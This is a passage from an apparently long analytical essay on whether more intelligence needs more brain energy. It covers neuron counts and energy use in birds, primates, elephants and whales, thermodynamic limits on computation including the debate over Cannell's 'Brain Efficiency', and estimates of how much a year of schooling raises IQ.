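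| Species | Brain mass | Cortical neurons | Cortical neurons per gram of brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion | 11 million |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion | 13–16 million |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion | 19 million |
| Giraffe | 700 g | 1.7 billion | 2.4 million |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | 1.2 million |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion | 1.3 million |

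A giraffe's brain is more than four times as heavy as a baboon's but has fewer cortical neurons. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, packed less densely, while in primates neuron size hardly increases with brain size. According to Scientific American's article, a rodent with 100 billion neurons, slightly more than a human has, would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

Neuron counts also provide the best evidence from other species that higher intelligence requires more energy. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) divided the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons in three rodent and three primate species, including humans. Brain mass varied more than 3,600-fold across the six species, but energy use per neuron varied by only about 40%. A billion neurons used about 6 kilocalories a day. If cleverer animals have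 more neurons, and every neuron needs the same amount of energy, then cleverer animals need more energy. Birds are an obvious group in which to test whether energy use per neuron stays the same.

### Many neurons in a small skull

Seweryn Olkowicz, Martin Kocourek and colleagues counted neurons in 28 bird species for *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). The brains of parrots and songbirds contained, on average, twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. A macaw's 20-gram brain has as many neurons as a squirrel monkey's 30-gram brain. Parrots and corvids (the family of crows, ravens and jays) also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex.

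*Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016) reports counts as high as 3.14 billion neurons in a parrot and 2.17 billion in a songbird. The article describes these as forebrain neurons, but they appear to be totals for the whole brain. If each neuron used as much energy as a mammalian one, 3.14 billion neurons would use about 19 kilocalories a day, which is a lot for a flying bird.

Kaya von Eugen, Heike Endepols and colleagues therefore measured how much energy bird neurons use. They used FDG-PET to measure glucose use per gram of brain in ten pigeons, awake and anaesthetised, and divided it by the number of neurons per gram from the 2016 counts. A pigeon neuron used about a third as much glucose as an average mammalian one, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022).

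This can be put in watts. A human brain uses 17 watts and has about 86 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel's average for the six mammals is 6% higher per neuron than the human figure, so

$$\text{human: } \frac{17\ \text{W}}{86 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.20\ \text{nW}, \qquad \text{pigeon: } \frac{1.06 \times 0.20\ \text{nW}}{3} \approx 0.07\ \text{nW},$$

where a nanowatt (nW) is a billionth of a watt. At the pigeon's rate, 17 watts would run about 240 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as a human has. The calculation assumes that the pigeons in the scanner had the same neuron density as the ones Olkowicz's team counted. It also treats all neurons in a brain as alike, which they aren't. In Herculano-Houzel's data, a neuron in the cortex uses about 17 times as much energy as one in the cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement.

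Birds have fewer cerebellar neurons for each pallial neuron than mammals do, so a larger share of cerebellar neurons can't explain why bird neurons use less energy on average. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* gives the ratio of pallial to cerebellar neurons as 0.26 in mammals, 0.98 in songbirds, 1.6 in parrots and 0.7 in other birds, including pigeons. If each type of neuron used as much energy as it does in mammals, the pigeon's mix would use about 1.8 times as much energy per neuron as a mammal's. Adjusted for this difference, pigeon neurons may use closer to a fifth than a third of the energy that mammalian neurons do.

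Researchers disagree about how surprising this is. Scientific American's *Pigeon Neurons Use Much Less Energy Than Those of Mammals* quotes Herculano-Houzel as saying that, given how densely birds' neurons are packed, the difference is "exactly the math you'd expect." If a gram of bird brain has two to three times as many neurons, and each uses a third as much energy, the gram uses between two thirds and all of the energy that a gram of mammal brain does. On this view, energy use depends on the amount of tissue, and each bird neuron uses less because it is smaller. Von Eugen thinks small cells can't be the whole explanation. Birds' warmer bodies may let their neurons work faster, or their brains may be arranged so that neurons exchange signals more easily. Measurements in crows and parrots would help, since pigeons are not especially clever or rich in neurons.

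### Ravens against apes

The fact that bird neurons use little energy matters here mainly because birds do a lot with them. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) gave eight hand-raised ravens a set of tests that other researchers had used on chimpanzees and orangutans, adapted for an animal that points with its beak. In one test of understanding intentions, an experimenter hid food in one of two cups, and a colleague then tried and failed to open the cup with the food. The raven passed if it chose that cup first. In another test, the birds had to tell a larger quantity from a smaller one.

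The ravens did about as well as the apes on both kinds of test, though they were slightly worse on tests of cause and effect and of communication, and much worse at keeping track of food that had been moved. In Pika and colleagues' statistical model, a chimpanzee's odds of choosing correctly were about 4.5 times a raven's on the spatial tests, but only 1.3 to 1.7 times on the others. The study tested eight ravens, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. The ravens also scored as well at four months old as at sixteen months, so they didn't need a long childhood to reach that level.

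If a raven has 2.17 billion neurons, the highest count for a songbird in the 2016 study, and each uses as much energy as a pigeon's, its brain runs on about 0.15 watts. On the mammalian scaling given earlier, a chimpanzee's brain uses about 6 watts, or 40 times as much. Even if raven neurons used as much energy as human ones, the chimpanzee's brain would use 14 times as much as the raven's.

Neuron numbers don't explain this result very well either. Even if all 2.17 billion of the raven's neurons were in its forebrain, it would have only about a third as many there as a chimpanzee has in its cortex. So either the raven gets more out of each neuron, or the tests don't require most of what a chimpanzee's extra neurons can do. There is good reason to suspect the tests, because Pika and colleagues mention that long-tailed macaques and baboons got results largely comparable with the apes' on the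 same battery, and a baboon has less than half as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee. If the battery can't separate baboons from chimpanzees, a raven's matching a chimpanzee on it is weaker evidence than it seems. The result still shows that a brain running on a fraction of a watt can handle numbers, causes and other animals' intentions at a level people used to credit only to large mammals.

### Whether the saving is hardware or software

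Fitting more neurons into the same space, with each using less energy, is mostly an improvement in hardware. University of Vienna's *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains* compares it to a new style of computer chip that fits more transistors into less silicon. *Bird brains* suggests that dense packing may also increase speed, because signals travel shorter distances.

The way bird brains are organised affects what they can do more than how much energy they save. Birds have no layered cortex like a mammal's, and Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024) conclude in *Why birds are smart* that complex thinking doesn't require one. They propose four features that clever birds and clever mammals evolved separately. *What makes birds so smart?* (2024) lists them: many neurons in the regions that combine information, an area that works like the prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to those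 regions, and patterns of activity that can hold something in working memory. Only the number of neurons is plainly hardware. The other features concern how neurons connect and behave, and a larger supply of energy wouldn't create them.

A neuron that uses less energy may also do less. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds lack pyramidal neurons, the cells whose long extensions link distant parts of a mammal's cortex, and so would need more neurons to make the same computations. The number of synapses matters too, since energy use per synapse is roughly constant in a mammal's cortex. If pigeon neurons have a third as many synapses as mammalian ones, birds use the same energy per synapse but spread the synapses over more cells. Measuring glucose use per neuron can't distinguish that from really saving energy on computation. So the figure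 of 240 billion neurons on 17 watts doesn't show how to build a better human brain. But the strict version of the energy view requires a fixed amount of energy for each unit of ability, and the birds make it hard to say what that unit would be.

### Elephants and whales

The total number of neurons in a brain can be a poor guide to an animal's abilities. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps because elephants need very fine control of their trunks or because they communicate with sounds too low for people to hear. The cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but had only about a third as many neurons. Elephants have excellent long-term memories, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* describes them as worse than chimpanzees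 at using tools and recognising themselves in a mirror.

More brain tissue isn't enough for higher intelligence, and neither are more neurons if they are in the wrong part of the brain. It is less clear whether the elephant also shows that more power isn't enough. Scaling by brain mass suggests that an elephant's brain uses about 45 watts. Using Herculano-Houzel's separate averages for cortical and cerebellar neurons gives almost exactly the same total as for a human, because nearly all of the elephant's extra neurons are in the cerebellum, where neurons use much less energy. But the elephant's cortical neurons are enormous, so they probably use more than the average. Herculano-Houzel's later work, cited by Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, found that larger neurons do get more energy than smaller ones in the adult brain, so the idea of a fixed energy budget per neuron now looks doubtful even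 among mammals.

Pilot whales seemed to be an even clearer case. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) examined ten long-finned pilot whales and estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which is nearly all of the cortex. That is about twice the human number, in the region where humans are supposed to excel. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell relies on this figure for one of three examples of lineages that evolved very large brains.

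Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think Mortensen's figure is more than ten times too high. Mortensen's team counted cells under a microscope in small samples, about 200 neurons per whale, and scaled up. An earlier team had used the same approach to estimate 12.8 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale. When Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dissolved half of a minke whale's brain and counted the nuclei, they got 3.2 billion for the whole cortex. That is close to the number predicted by the rule that fits the whale's relatives, such as giraffes and antelopes. The same rule predicts about 3 billion for a short-finned pilot whale.

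They blame the old estimates on counting too few cells in too few places, but that can't fully explain them. Counting 200 neurons gives a random error of only about 7%, and Mortensen's ten whales all had estimates between 29 and 46 billion neurons. Sampling unusually dense spots isn't enough either, because the densest block of grey matter in the new minke study had about 4,500 neurons per milligram, while the old minke estimate would require an average of about 11,000. One of the two methods must have a systematic error, such as an antibody that misses some whale neurons or a microscopist who mistakes other cells for neurons. The lower count seems more likely to be right because it fits the pattern in many other mammals, but it comes from a single whale.

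Either count makes it hard to equate ability with the size of the brain hardware. If Mortensen and colleagues are right, an animal can have twice as many cortical neurons as a human without anything like human achievements. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues' count would mean that a brain twice as heavy as a human's can have fewer cortical neurons than a chimpanzee's. Whales may also use some of their brain's energy to keep it warm in cold water. All the cortical neurons in a minke whale contain a protein that can release energy as heat, compared with about 35% in its land relatives.

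*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that even when neuron counts are accurate, their link with cognitive performance is too noisy to predict how an animal behaves, especially across distantly related groups. Counts also vary widely within a species. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies of the human cortex with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, in which individuals differed by 100% or more.

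### From chimpanzee to human

Comparing humans with chimpanzees avoids many of these problems, because the two species have similar cells and a recent common ancestor. A human brain is about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's, has about two and a half times as many cortical neurons, and uses roughly 17 watts instead of 6. Human brains also take longer to develop than those of other primates, so their high demand for glucose lasts longer, as *The Emergence of Rod-Cone Cellular Interaction* notes.

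The simplest explanation of the gap in ability is scale. *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (Herculano-Houzel, 2012) describes the human brain as an enlarged primate brain with no special surplus of neurons. In fact, the rule for primates in the 2025 whale paper predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a brain of human size, 50% more than people have. If the human brain just has more of the ordinary parts, then its extra ability comes from those additional parts, which use the extra 11 watts. This is the best example in nature to support the view that higher intelligence needs more energy.

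The rival explanation is that humans pull ahead because they learn from one another. A chimpanzee has to work out most things for itself or copy them from a few neighbours, and much of what it discovers is lost when it dies. A child who learns to speak can learn the results of thousands of years of other people's trial and error. Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared two-and-a-half-year-old children with chimpanzees that were about ten years old on average, using the test battery that Pika's team later adapted for ravens. The children did much better on the social tests, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, but no better on tests of space, quantities and causes. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special skills for taking part in a culture, rather than simply more general intelligence than apes.

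This is good evidence that the social difference appears early. It is weaker evidence against scale, because a toddler's brain is still developing and a ten-year-old chimpanzee's is close to mature. Comparing adults would test scale more fairly, and adult humans would easily outperform chimpanzees at physical reasoning. But they would also have had decades of cultural learning, so the comparison couldn't show whether scale or culture explained their advantage.

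People who lived 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, and presumably used about as much power, yet they had no writing, mathematics or metal tools. Almost everything that makes human achievements look so far beyond a chimpanzee's came later, with no increase in the power each brain used, so brain size can't explain that part of the gap. But the larger human brain probably does matter for absorbing culture, because chimpanzees raised in human homes, surrounded by language, have not learned to talk or think like children.

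The two explanations may also reinforce each other. Cannell suggests that humans could sustain brains several times larger than normal for their energy budget because language and culture made intelligence unusually useful. As there was more to learn, a slightly larger brain would have become worth the extra energy, and people with larger brains could then have added to the knowledge available.

If larger brains explain most of the gain in intelligence from chimpanzees to humans, a similar gain beyond humans would require tripling the brain again, which would raise its power use from 17 watts to about 44 at the mammalian scaling. If culture explains most of it, the next large gain could come from better things to learn and better ways of learning them, in brains that still use 17 watts.

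## Whether physics leaves room for a better brain at the same power

Every animal in these comparisons thinks with neurons, so the comparisons can't show what a very different kind of brain could do on 17 watts. Physics can help, because computing takes some unavoidable energy whatever the computer is made of.

### The least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out a minimum for one basic step, erasing a bit. A memory that holds one bit is in one of two states. Erasing it means forcing it into a chosen state, say 0, whatever it held before. Two possibilities become one, so the memory loses entropy of *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, and at temperature *T* this means releasing heat of at least *kT* ln 2. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin,

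$$kT \ln 2 = 1.38 \times 10^{-23}\ \text{J/K} \times 310\ \text{K} \times 0.693 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J}.$$

This is the Landauer limit. At that rate, the brain's power would be enough for

$$\frac{17\ \text{J/s}}{3 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J}} \approx 6 \times 10^{21}\ \text{erasures per second}.$$

The brain seems to do far less than this. *More than MACs* (2025) assumes 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses and an average of 0.7 spikes a second. If each spike arriving at a synapse counts as one operation, the brain performs 70 trillion to 700 trillion operations a second, and each uses as much energy as 8 million to 80 million erasures at the limit. Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion in 2021, putting the brain's energy use at about a million times the limit, according to a passage quoted in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*.

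### Cannell's case that little of the gap is usable

Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that most of this gap is unavailable, because a working computer has to do more than erase bits.

It has to be reliable, for one thing. Heat jostles every switch at random, and the chance that it knocks a switch over an energy barrier of height *E* is roughly

$$e^{-E/kT}.$$

If the barrier is only *kT* ln 2 high, this comes to one half, so the switch is right only half the time. Physicists usually measure such barriers in electronvolts, and one electronvolt is about 54 times the Landauer limit. A switch with a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts fails about one time in 40, and one with a barrier of one electronvolt fails less than once in ten quadrillion times.

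Signals also have to travel. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which copies the bit from the tile before and uses up to one electronvolt (about 10⁻¹⁹ joules) in doing so. His figures imply about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites, or 10¹⁸ nanometres. If they carry an average of 10 bits a second,

$$10\ \text{bits/s} \times 10^{18}\ \text{nm} \times 10^{-19}\ \text{J per bit per nm} = 1\ \text{W}.$$

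With less reliable signalling, the figure falls to about 0.1 watts.

Finally, a synapse scales the incoming signal by the strength of the connection, rather than just passing on a 0 or a 1. It does this by letting more or fewer ions through. If *n* ions cross on average, the number varies at random by about √*n*. To distinguish 256 levels (8 bits of precision), a synapse therefore needs about 256² ≈ 65,000 ions, and Cannell's fuller calculation gives about 100,000. That is close to the number that cross the membrane when a real synapse transmits. At 100,000 ions per operation and 0.1 electronvolts per ion, 100 trillion operations a second would take about 0.16 watts, and ten times as many would take 1.6 watts.

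The unavoidable total is then one or two watts. Cannell compares this with a 10-watt brain, a figure close to the estimate that counts only energy reaching ATP, and concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

A tenfold gain in efficiency would still be large. A brain that got ten times as many operations from each joule could do on 17 watts what would now take 170 watts, whereas going from a chimpanzee's brain to a human one took less than a threefold rise in power. Even if Cannell is right about all of this, physics may allow a much better brain at the same power.

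### What thermodynamics requires and what engineers find hard

The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil disputes each step in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but a machine can in principle recover most of the barrier's energy, and only *kT* ln 2 has to end up as heat. Precision doesn't require 100,000 ions, because a digital device could multiply two 8-bit numbers by erasing at most 16 bits. That takes about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with thousands in Cannell's estimate. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

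Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which discard their intermediate results. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run each step backwards, and so would avoid erasing bits. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) confirms that such a machine could in principle use almost no energy, but that practical problems always bring some losses back. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), an interview published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Wolpert reports that most statistical physicists consider reversible computing a non-starter. That makes Cannell's restriction reasonable for machines anyone is likely to build soon. But it also makes his limit a claim about engineering, and such limits tend to change over time.

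The estimate for wiring held up worst. The physicist Steven Byrnes argues in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that there is no fundamental minimum energy loss per unit length of wire. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Energy loss rises with the square of the voltage, so running the wires at the transistors' voltage loses about 500,000 times as much energy as necessary. Engineers accept this because fitting a tiny voltage converter to every transistor is extremely difficult. Byrnes's own formula for ordinary chips gives losses close to Cannell's supposed limit, so he regards the match between that limit and real chips as a coincidence.

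Another critic used a coaxial cable already on sale as a counterexample. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces the calculation, in which a 100-metre cable that loses 0.9 watts could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with about 10 at the low end of Cannell's range.

Unlike a metal cable, an axon has to regenerate its spike along the way by letting ions in and pumping them out again, so the cable doesn't show that a brain could save as much energy. But Cannell later estimated that axons wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation, use about a twentieth as much energy per bit as the thinnest bare ones, which puts them below even the low end of his range for the limit. Myelinated axons take up more space, so brains can't use them everywhere, and the supposed minimum is therefore a trade-off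 between energy and space.

Cannell also argued that heat stops the brain from being much smaller. If a 10-watt brain could lose heat only by radiating it, its surface would reach about 90 °C, and the surface of a brain a tenth as wide with the same output would reach more than 800 °C. Critics pointed out that blood cools the brain by direct contact, so the radiation formula hardly applies. One added that a brain half as wide might get no hotter, because its wires would be half as long and use half the power, and the heat would have half as far to travel. Cannell answered that he had given the temperatures only to show how much cooling a brain needs. He also said that shorter wires wouldn't reduce the energy used at synapses, and that a given flow of coolant can remove only so much heat. The two sides never resolved this, but it matters little here because a better brain of normal size running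 on 17 watts would give off the same heat as any other 17-watt brain.

### Where each side stood at the end

Much of this argument took place under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a post by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been impressed by Cannell's analysis and wanted experts to test it. DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and Ege Erdil shared the prize in July 2023. Gietelink Oldenziel awarded it for new technical arguments and didn't rule on who was right, but had become "much more skeptical" of Cannell's view. Gietelink Oldenziel thought the tile model of wires was probably invalid but still found Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

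Cannell agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation", but otherwise kept his position. Byrnes thought the dispute mattered little for AI, because the electricity for a machine that used a thousand times the brain's power would still cost less per hour than a minimum-wage worker.

The critics have the stronger argument on thermodynamics. The basic laws don't imply that the brain is within a factor of ten of the best possible computer. Cannell may still be roughly right about the narrower question of how much anyone could improve a computer made of membranes, salt water and proteins.

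### Why the estimates differ by a factor of millions

One participant in the prize thread found Cannell's conclusion impossible to believe. A single spike at a synapse releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules and sends thousands of ions across a membrane, and the cell then has to pump them all back. The participant couldn't see how that could be close to the most efficient way of sending one signal. Cannell answered that the synapse also stores a connection strength, multiplies the signal by it, adjusts that strength and boosts the signal, and that a digital circuit would need tens of thousands of transistors or more to do the same.

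Measurements of neurons support the sceptic's view, at least if what matters is the information transmitted. *Brain activity and cognition* describes work by Simon Laughlin and colleagues on blowflies, whose visual neurons used about 10,000 molecules of ATP for each bit. One molecule of ATP in a living cell releases roughly 30 times the Landauer limit, so each bit took about 300,000 times the limit. The figure would differ in other animals and kinds of neuron.

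At the other extreme, *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the brain at only 1.26 times its Landauer limit. The working appears in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025). It assumes that the brain can perform 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and that each involves 128 bits:

$$3 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J} \times 128 \times 6.24 \times 10^{18}\ \text{per second} \approx 2.4\ \text{W}.$$

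It compares this with 3 watts, its estimate of the power the brain uses for computing and communicating. The size of the gap depends almost entirely on the number of operations per second. If that number is 100 trillion instead, the limit falls to about 0.00004 watts, and the brain uses about 80,000 times that much.

| Estimate | What it counts | Brain's energy use compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
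| Rates from *More than MACs* | One erasure per spike at a synapse | 8–80 million times |
| Blowfly neurons in *Brain activity and cognition* | Bits of visual information | About 300,000 times |
| *Brain Efficiency* | Reliable 8-bit operations, plus wiring | Up to about 10 times |
| *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations of 128 bits | 1.26 times |

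The figure of 1.26 is hard to take seriously. A commenter in the prize thread used a gas to illustrate the problem. Simulating its particles' movements might take a quadrillion calculations a second, but the gas itself isn't calculating anything. Similarly, a detailed model of a neuron may need a huge number of operations that contribute nothing to thought. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the limit, and mentions that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

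The limit is more useful as a ceiling on how much computing the brain could be doing, which is how Joe Carlsmith uses it in a report for Open Philanthropy. Even then it is very loose. The physicist Jared Kaplan, in an interview with Open Philanthropy, compared it to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly calls limits of this kind "conceptual yardsticks" and argues that two systems' efficiency can be compared only under stated rules about what to count.

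### Noise, speed and thicker fibres

The trade-offs inside neurons are a better guide to what a biological brain could gain. Ion channels, the proteins that open and close pores in a neuron's membrane, are so small that ordinary heat can open or close them by accident. Laughlin told Scientific American that a stiffer channel would open by accident less often but would take more energy to open when needed. Neurons instead rely on many loose channels acting together.

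Averaging like this gets expensive quickly. If each channel's random error has size σ and the errors are independent, the error in the average of *n* channels is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

To halve the error, a neuron needs four times as many channels, and to cut it to a tenth, a hundred times as many. Each open channel lets in ions that the pumps must remove, so energy use rises roughly in proportion to the number of channels, *n*. Making neurons smaller also increases the error, because a thin axon has room for few channels. Laughlin's calculations suggest that the brain's thinnest axons already produce about six accidental spikes a second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

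Faster signals also take more energy. An axon's energy use rises in proportion to its width, but its speed rises only with the square root of its width, so an axon that carried signals twice as fast would have to be four times as wide and use four times the energy. Its cross-section would be 16 times as large, so a brain full of such axons would have its neurons much farther apart, which would cancel some of the gain in speed. Myelin also speeds up signals, but it takes up space.

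These rules make it hard to improve a brain by making every part faster or more precise, but a brain could save energy where its synapses need less precision. Each bit of precision that a synapse can do without cuts the number of ions it needs to a quarter, so a 5-bit synapse needs 1/64 as many as an 8-bit one. Synapses measured in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, average around 5 bits. If that is typical of the whole brain, Cannell's minimum for synapses falls from between 0.1 and 1 watts to less than 0.02. He replies that a few very precise synapses account for most of the energy. Either way, a brain that used high precision only where it helped could run many more synapses on the same power.

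*Beyond scaling* argues that as a brain grows, the energy it needs for communication rises faster than the energy it needs for computation, and that primates have coped by giving a smaller share of their neurons long-distance connections. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Scientific American that he expects diminishing returns from adding brain cells.

But cutting long connections seems to make a brain less able. Emiliano Santarnecchi found that people with higher IQs had more direct routes between brain areas, and Edward Bullmore's team found something similar for working memory in 29 people. Bullmore concluded that a clever brain can't simply minimise its wiring. This is weak support for the energy view, because Bullmore's sample was small and the EEG study of 165 people described earlier found longer paths in the more able. Two brains with the same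 total length of wiring could also have very different routes, depending on where the long connections go.

### Operations per joule and thought per operation

Even a strict limit on operations per joule wouldn't limit how much thinking a brain can do, because some methods need far fewer operations than others. Someone who adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time performs 999 additions. Someone who knows the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 needs one addition, one multiplication and one halving. If every operation used the least energy that physics allows, the second person would still need only about a three-hundredth as much. More generally,

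$$\frac{\text{answers}}{\text{second}} = \text{watts} \times \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{joule}} \times \frac{\text{answers}}{\text{operation}}.$$

Landauer's limit and the points about ions, wires and noise concern only the middle term on the right. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) relates a system's minimum energy use to the number of irreversible operations in its computation, so an algorithm that performed fewer of them would have a lower minimum.

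Multiplication shows how bad the last term can be in a brain. A commenter under *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* estimated that a person takes more than two minutes to multiply two long decimal numbers. In that time the brain uses about 2,100 joules and performs more than 10 quadrillion synaptic operations. A chip needs a few billionths of a joule for the same multiplication, even if it has to fetch the numbers from memory. The brain is also doing other things in those two minutes, such as seeing and keeping the body upright, but they can't explain a difference of about a trillion times. Even if all its synapses were perfectly efficient, the brain would still be very inefficient at arithmetic.

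Critics in the prize thread distinguished synaptic operations from useful ones. Cannell replied that engineers also count a chip's operations without asking whether the program uses them well. That is true, so his energy figures describe only hardware.

Better methods have limits of their own. Finding the largest of *n* unsorted numbers takes at least *n* − 1 comparisons, because every number except the largest has to be the smaller one in at least one comparison. Mathematicians can prove minimums like this for well-defined tasks, but nobody has proved one for understanding an argument or inventing a theory, so we can't make a comparable calculation of how close the brain's methods are to the best possible.

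### Whether the brain's algorithms are near their best

Cannell thinks they are fairly close, and his best evidence is about vision. In *Brain Efficiency* he notes that people can recognise what they see in a tenth of a second to a second. Each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain has time for only about a dozen to a hundred steps in a row. Artificial networks trained on photographs also develop filters in their first layers that resemble those in the first visual area of the cortex, which suggests that evolution and engineering found the same solution. Cannell extends this to the rest of the cortex on the grounds that it is a general learning system, and that the visual part will learn to handle sound if it receives signals from the ears instead.

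The small number of steps shows that the brain is fast given how slow its components are. It doesn't show that the brain uses little energy, because billions of neurons can work at once during each step, and the total energy depends on all of them. Cannell acknowledges that size is a more complicated question than speed. The similar filters are better evidence, though they come from the earliest and simplest stage of vision.

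The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals all have the same basic arrangement in their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory for sequences of events. Such different lineages arrived at the same design, which suggests it may be hard to improve on. But these are some of the brain's oldest functions, and selection has had hundreds of millions of years to work on them, compared with about 5,000 years, or 200 generations, for writing.

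Critics of Cannell made this point about time, and one added that a rat's brain would probably also look nearly optimal by the measures in his essay, such as energy, heat and the number of steps. Someone who had seen only rats could have used the same reasoning to predict that no animal would ever be much more intelligent. Cannell answers that human brains are scaled-up primate brains, and that language then let each person learn from everyone else's experience. This explains how people became more intelligent than rats without better basic circuits, but it also implies that a brain can look nearly optimal on these measures while a huge improvement is still possible.

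Cannell also reasons that evolution tuned the brain's hardware and its learning rules over the same period, so if one is efficient, the other should be too. That is plausible for learning rules that all mammals share, but much less so for algebra. Algebra is too recent for selection to have built a circuit for it, so people do it with circuits that evolved for something else. Critics also pointed to how much people differ in ability, as in the exchange about von Neumann. Cannell attributed those differences to small hardware advantages multiplied by different experience.

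Cannell concedes that the argument about software is "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. He also accepts that the brain is probably inefficient at recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers. AI developers have since found large savings in their own software, which is another reason to doubt that the brain's software is near its limit. But Cannell's view of the cortex as a general learner doesn't rule out large gains on 17 watts. If evolution finished tuning the brain's learning machinery long ago, a person's ability at algebra depends mainly on what they learn and how well someone teaches them.

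## What upbringing, schooling and practice can add to the same brain

Researchers can measure the effect of schooling better than that of any other part of the environment children develop in, because how much schooling many children get depends on laws and birthdays. People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, but that alone is weak evidence that schooling raises scores, since brighter children also tend to stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 28 studies of about 616,000 people that tried to separate the effect of schooling from this tendency.

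### How much a year of school adds

Some of these studies tested people in childhood and again much later, to see whether those with more schooling scored higher the second time than others with the same childhood score.

Other studies used changes in the law. In the 1960s Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, but municipalities made the change at different times, so researchers could compare young men whose required schooling differed in length. Scores from the military draft suggested a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of schooling.

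The remaining studies used the cutoff date for starting school. Two children born a day apart, on either side of the cutoff, are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling. A jump in test scores at the cutoff therefore shows the effect of a year of school, separate from the effect of age.

| How the studies isolated schooling | IQ points per extra year | After allowing for selective publication |
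|---|---|---|
| Same childhood score, different amounts of school | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Change in the law | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The highest figure, from the cutoff studies, is the least useful for judging how schooling affects adult intelligence. The children in those studies were about ten years old, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether their advantage lasted into adulthood. The advantage was also larger on tests of school subjects (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points).

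The lowest figure may still be too high, because a childhood test is never perfectly accurate. Suppose future university students have a true average IQ of 110 and other children 100, and that 90% of the variation in test scores within each group reflects real differences. If a child from each group scores 105, the future student was probably a little unlucky on the day and the other child a little lucky. Their true levels differ by

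$$(1 - 0.9) \times (110 - 100) = 1\ \text{point}.$$

If a test before university scores a student one point too low, the student will seem to have gained a point from university when tested again years later, even if university did nothing. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reports that the apparent benefit of higher education shrinks once the analysis allows for this kind of error.

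Studies of laws that lengthened compulsory schooling give the most trustworthy estimate, about two IQ points per extra year. The gain seems to last, since it was no smaller in people tested at around 70 than in those tested at 18. But the estimate comes from pupils who would otherwise have left school as soon as they could, so it may not apply to a keen student considering a doctorate. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reaches a similar figure, 2.4 points a year, using genetic variants linked to longer schooling. That method works only if the variants affect intelligence solely through schooling, which is hard to establish.

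If each extra year of school added two IQ points and the gains kept accumulating, gaining 60 points would take 30 extra years. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob know of no rigorous study that has tested whether gains accumulate this way.

### What the extra year does to the brain

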